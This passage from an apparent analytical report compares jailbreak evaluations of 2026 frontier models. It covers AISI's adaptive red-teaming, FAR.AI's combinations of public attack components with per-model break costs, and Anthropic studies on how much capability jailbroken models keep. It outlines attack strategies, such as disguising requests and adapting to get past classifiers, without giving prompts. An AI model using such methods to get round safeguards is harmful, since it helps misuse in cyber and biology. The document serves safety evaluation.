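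The results also weaken part of OpenAI's case for concentrating on universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity. OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns with the model, so an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for every turn would have to put in rapidly growing effort and work with a less capable model. That seems right for narrow jailbreaks, but AISI found techniques that kept working throughout long tasks, so the need for many turns gave little protection against them.

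OpenAI's tests of its own safeguards suggest one reason AISI kept succeeding on cyber misuse. On difficult examples, the full monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8 per cent of dangerous biology exchanges and 80.6 per cent of dangerous cyber exchanges, so it missed nearly four times as large a share of the cyber exchanges. The two sets of examples may not be equally hard, so this ratio is only a rough guide.

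### Private red teams and a very large search

Four private organisations also attacked GPT-5.6 before its release. They started on 3 June and worked for more than a month, with much the same access to the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels. OpenAI first checked whether an attack worked on several examples in biology or cybersecurity. It then tried the promising attacks on longer tests of cyber ability, because it considers attacks that keep working throughout a long task the most urgent to block.

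OpenAI says it mitigated everything these testers found before launch. It doesn't say how many universal jailbreaks they found or how long each one took, which would have been more informative. If the testers found as many in a fifth week as in the first, the mitigations had done little to make new jailbreaks rare, whereas finding almost none would be good evidence that the system was getting harder to break.

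OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks automatically, using computation equivalent to running one A100, a common AI chip, for more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years). The company tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a benchmark of realistic cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards then in place, an attacker using the jailbreak could complete 10 per cent of the tasks. After further mitigations, the figure fell to zero.

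The zero applies to one attack that OpenAI already had when it designed the mitigations. This matters because AISI also reported jailbreaks for OpenAI to fix, and then found others.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests safeguards by attacking them. Anthropic says some of the strongest jailbreaks in a study described below came from its partnerships with CAISI and AISI. CAISI judged Fable 5's safeguards favourably, but we can't compare that judgement with AISI's findings because we don't know how many hours or attacks it was based on.

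### Fifteen hundred attacks from public parts

FAR.AI tested whether a model withstands attacks that almost anyone could assemble. Its researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online communities. They rewrote these blocks in a general form because developers tend to patch the exact prompts that circulate online. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

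Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 combinations at random. An experienced red-teamer then assembled another 500 from additions that tend to work in practice. Every model received the same 1,500 attacks through the developer's ordinary API.

Running every attack on all 360 harmful requests would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in three rounds. In the first, they tried each attack on eight requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If an attack worked on at least half of the requests in a domain, they tried it on 24 new ones from that domain. If it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72 requests in the domain and applied the 75 per cent threshold described earlier.

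This procedure should discard few good attacks by accident. An attack with an independent 75 per cent chance of succeeding on each request would fail more than half of the first eight less than 3 per cent of the time.

In July 2026, the four leading models fell into two very different groups.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
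|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone picking combinations at random would need about 16 attempts on average to find one for Grok and about 56 for Gemini. Many of these jailbreaks share building blocks, so the totals don't represent hundreds of separate weaknesses.

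Expert guidance made attacks far more successful against the weaker models. For Grok, 77 per cent of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3 per cent of the random ones. For Gemini, it was 46 per cent compared with 1.8 per cent. The expert hadn't tailored the attacks to either model. The two sets of attacks also did best on the same combinations of model and domain, with a rank correlation of 0.93, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently rather than discovered new ones.

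The dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes them as a measure of how hard an attack is to find, not as a market price. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, $14,000 is also a statistical lower bound that depends on how many attacks FAR.AI ran before giving up. A longer unsuccessful search would have raised it, even though the models would have been no more secure.

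### A blind spot in biology

FAR.AI also tested some earlier models. None of the 1,500 attacks worked on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while Grok 4.3 was vulnerable in every domain. Between Grok 4.3 and 4.5, the number of expert-guided universal jailbreaks for biology fell from 10 to 0, but in the other four domains the number stayed about the same or rose.

The improvement in biology may be smaller than it looks, because FAR.AI's automatic graders were least reliable there. They missed 33 per cent of the successful biology jailbreaks that people had identified, compared with 11.4 per cent in cybersecurity. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only 67 per cent and fail the test for a universal jailbreak. A cybersecurity jailbreak would need to work on about 85 per cent of requests to pass.

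The misses can't be quite so evenly spread, because the graders found 10 universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. But a zero in biology is still weaker evidence than a zero in cybersecurity for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok.

The requests were less of a problem. Half were technical questions that FAR.AI had designed to be harmful whatever the user's stated purpose, and two outside specialists reviewed each one. The specialists sometimes disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where the same procedure may have industrial uses. But the models refused almost all of these requests as harmful when asked directly, and a few doubtful requests couldn't explain a difference between 448 universal jailbreaks and none.

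### How both results can be true

The two groups tested some of the same models. In the spring, AISI took six hours to break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. At the end of June, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any domain. AISI broke GPT-5.6 Sol in every round before its release on 9 July, and FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks failed against it the following week.

The table sets out what each group did. All the FAR.AI results use the same test.

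| Tester and target | Access and effort | Bar for success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, better-defended system of 2025, biology | More than seven hours of expert work | Answers nearly as accurate as without safeguards, across a range of requests | Universal jailbreak |
| AISI, GPT-5.5, cyber | Six hours of work by specialists | Every malicious request supplied by OpenAI | Universal jailbreak |
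| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol, cyber | Inside view of the safeguards, several rounds, often hours per jailbreak | Universal jailbreaks, some of which had to work in long agent tasks | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
| Timm and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, five domains | Ordinary programming interface, 1,500 fixed attacks per model | At least three-quarters of 72 requests in one domain | None |
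| Timm and colleagues, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, five domains | As above | As above | 448 and 249 |

The most important difference is that FAR.AI's attacks could not adapt. Each was fixed before the model saw it, and any follow-up messages were scripted and did not depend on the model's answers. An expert at AISI sends a prompt, looks at how the system responds, changes the part that failed and tries again. After six hours, the expert has an attack built for that system. FAR.AI left such methods out of the first version of its test because searching against a live model for every attack would have cost too much. Its researchers say that adaptive methods can work especially well against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress.

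Developers can also retrain their safeguards on variants of public techniques, so an attack that combines those techniques probably resembles examples in their classifiers' training data. Experts therefore look for attacks unlike those examples.

Even among fixed attacks, FAR.AI tried only a tiny fraction of the 100 million possible combinations. When none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent interval), which would mean almost 400,000 universal jailbreaks. The real number is probably much lower, because the expert-guided attacks also failed, and on the weaker models these had succeeded 12 to 26 times as often as random ones.

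Timing may explain some of the difference. OpenAI changed its safeguards after AISI reported jailbreaks, so FAR.AI tested a repaired system. But the repairs probably don't explain all of it, because AISI kept finding new jailbreaks after OpenAI fixed earlier ones.

A score of zero in FAR.AI's test also doesn't rule out narrower jailbreaks, such as the one Amazon's researchers had found in Fable 5 a month earlier. FAR.AI calls the test a minimum standard, which a secure model should pass but an insecure model might pass too.

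The two sets of results therefore apply to different attackers. Someone who collects techniques from forums and runs them through a script will probably fail against the best-defended systems. A specialist with inside information can still succeed, often within a day. Neither group has measured how often a skilled attacker succeeds without inside information, when persisting for weeks and having to avoid being banned. Developers' threat models give this case the most weight.

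### Picking an easier model

An attacker who fails against Fable 5 can try Gemini or Grok. FAR.AI argues that the security of frontier models as a group therefore depends greatly on the weakest ones attackers can reach.

This is true to the extent that the weaker models can give the same help. FAR.AI's graders checked whether answers were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were correct, so its results don't show how useful a jailbroken Grok 4.5 would be for making a weapon. If three models are about equally capable, an attacker will use the one that costs $58 to break, but if the best-defended model is also by far the most capable, its safeguards protect help that the attacker can't get elsewhere.

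Open-weight models widen the choice further. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In July 2026, a joint assessment by AISI and CAISI found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 also trailed the leading closed American models in cybersecurity. These tests measured ability, not safeguards, but safeguards on an open-weight model are easy to remove.

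If that gap persists, even perfect safeguards on a closed model would keep a given cyber ability from attackers for only about half a year. AISI still thinks the delay is valuable. It describes an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous ability before most attackers can use it, and can repair software or strengthen regulation. On this view, safeguards that take seven hours of expert effort to break may still be useful, provided that the people most likely to misuse the model lack that expertise.

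FAR.AI is more hopeful about closing the gap between developers. It notes that every weakness it found belongs to a known class with a known defence, and that the strongest safeguards in its test followed more than a year of work. It recommends that the other developers adopt similar layers and train their models not to let users override the developer's instructions.

The recommendations seem sensible, but because FAR.AI attacked complete systems from the outside, the test can't show which layer protected Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Google had already published its work on activation probes for Gemini by the time Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly, so having the technique is evidently not enough. A developer also has to apply it to the right subjects and accept the false refusals that a strict threshold causes.

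### The models released since September

There is less independent evidence on the newest models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) includes Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September. The study used automated attacks, some of which adapted to the model's answers. Five judge models from five companies then reviewed each apparent success, which counted only if at least four agreed.

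The strongest type of attack against each model was adaptive, and it succeeded on 8.8 per cent of requests to Fable 5.1, 5.0 per cent to Fable 5 and 8.5 per cent to Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had resisted all of FAR.AI's fixed attacks, so the result fits the view that adapting to the target matters, though the two studies used different requests and counted different things.

These percentages measure success on individual requests and are far below what would count as a universal jailbreak. An attack that works on 9 per cent of requests would usually be of little use to someone who needs help with many specific steps. The study's conclusion that the models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure" therefore seems too strong as a general statement.

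The success of attacks varied by subject. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded on 45.6 per cent of requests about psychological manipulation, and the model was also relatively weak on white-collar crime and violence. Fable 5 did worst on misinformation. Attacks involving exploit development and ransomware sometimes succeeded against Opus 4.8 but almost never against the two Fable models. We would expect this pattern from models that have extra classifiers for biology and cybersecurity and depend mainly on their own training for everything else.

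The rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is also consistent with Anthropic's own tests, which found slightly weaker refusals. Because two separate results agree, the decline is probably real, at least outside the subjects that the classifiers cover.

OpenAI published the outside tests of GPT-6 Astra by Gray Swan and SecureBio described earlier, but neither counted universal jailbreaks. AISI's main publication on Astra, from September, covers unauthorised attacks that the model made on software suppliers in simulations, not its resistance to jailbreaks. AISI's list of research posts up to 23 November includes no jailbreak test of Astra, although AISI may have run one without publishing the results.

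### Does a jailbroken model stay useful?

A technique that defeats every safeguard may still make the model less accurate. In the Anthropic tests mentioned at the start, two disguising attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's correct answers on the science test GPQA Diamond by about 34 and 56 per cent. An attacker who can't check the answers would find it hard to rely on either attack.

In May 2026, other researchers at Anthropic reached a less comforting conclusion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models. Fifteen came from Anthropic's bug bounty, six from red-teamers at the British and American government institutes, and the rest from public sources. The models answered harmless multiple-choice questions from five tests, mostly about biology, with and without each jailbreak. For each jailbreak, the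 researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its score, while Claude Opus 4.6, with no limit on its reasoning, lost 7.7 per cent. On every test, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 outscored an unjailbroken Claude Sonnet 4.5. This comparison matters more to an attacker than the percentage lost, because a slightly impaired strong model may be more helpful than an intact weaker one.

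### What differs between the two studies

The models are an obvious difference. Many jailbreaks disguise the request, so the model has to decode it before answering. In transcripts from three models, Zhu and colleagues found that success at decoding a request was strongly correlated with answering it correctly (r = 0.79). Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several disguises that Haiku 4.5 could not. A more capable model therefore has less trouble with the disguise and more capacity left to answer the question.

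The measured damage also depends on the test. Across all the models, jailbreaks reduced scores by 21.8 per cent on GPQA Diamond, which requires the most reasoning of the five tests, and by 12 per cent on a biology test that mostly requires recall. The average over all five tests shows less damage than GPQA Diamond alone, which is the only test used for the Opus 4 figures.

Above all, the studies used different kinds of attack. The 7.7 per cent is an average over 28 jailbreaks, including simple ones that barely affect the model. Most of the 28 no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. The two attacks on Opus 4 belonged to types that had exploited weaknesses in those classifiers.

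Zhu and colleagues also measured how often each jailbreak got past the current biology classifier, which allows a fairer comparison. Some complicated disguises got past it on 52 to 92 per cent of requests but lowered the model's score by about a third. That is close to the 34 per cent that Opus 4 lost under the milder of its two attacks, so the old result still seems to hold for this kind of jailbreak.

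The classifier failed to block between 92 and 100 per cent of requests that used AISI's automated attack, and the attack lowered each of the three protected models' scores by less than 5 per cent. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning lost 2 per cent. Versions of the attack that were better at evading the classifier did not make the model's answers any worse. A developer can't assume that stronger classifiers will force attackers to accept worse answers.

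The 92 per cent result for the classifier is based on only 25 harmful requests, of which 23 got past it. The result also covers only that layer, because the researchers counted every exchange that the classifier didn't block, which would apparently include any in which the model itself refused. They measured the model's ability separately, on harmless questions. The study therefore shows that the attack can get past the classifier and leaves the model's ability almost intact, but it doesn't directly measure how many useful harmful answers an attacker would get.

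### Longer tasks

Multiple-choice questions are also easier than most of what an attacker would need a model to do. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave a longer agentic task to a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. A selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of 40 per cent, far more than on the question sets.

A small rise in errors at each step could produce a loss of this size. For example, a model that gets each step of a 20-step task right 98 per cent of the time finishes the task about 67 per cent of the time. If a jailbreak lowers the success rate at each step to 95 per cent, the model finishes only about 36 per cent of the time. Zhu and colleagues suggest that errors may compound in this way, but they haven't tested the explanation.

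OpenAI reports that jailbreaks reduced performance much less in cybersecurity. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0 per cent of CyberGym tasks under the best jailbreak from OpenAI's search, against 83.6 per cent without the jailbreak. These tasks involve hundreds of tool calls, so a jailbreak that disrupted each step even slightly would have noticeably lowered the score. OpenAI also says that AISI's jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's ability on public tests of offensive cyber skills.

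Anthropic averaged its results over several jailbreaks, whereas OpenAI reported the result for its best one. An attacker with a choice would use the best, so OpenAI's figure better indicates what a successful attacker could do with the model. The tasks and models also differ, and nobody has published the equivalent result for a long biology task with a jailbreak that also defeats the classifiers.

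Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on jailbreaks to make a model less capable when they argue that it is safe, unless they have tested the particular model, jailbreak and task. This revises part of Anthropic's 2025 argument that a jailbreak which badly degrades the model would be of little use. That argument still applies to jailbreaks that do badly degrade the model, but Anthropic's researchers have now shown that at least one technique gets past its classifiers without doing so. Their study covers only Claude models up to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with more capable ones.
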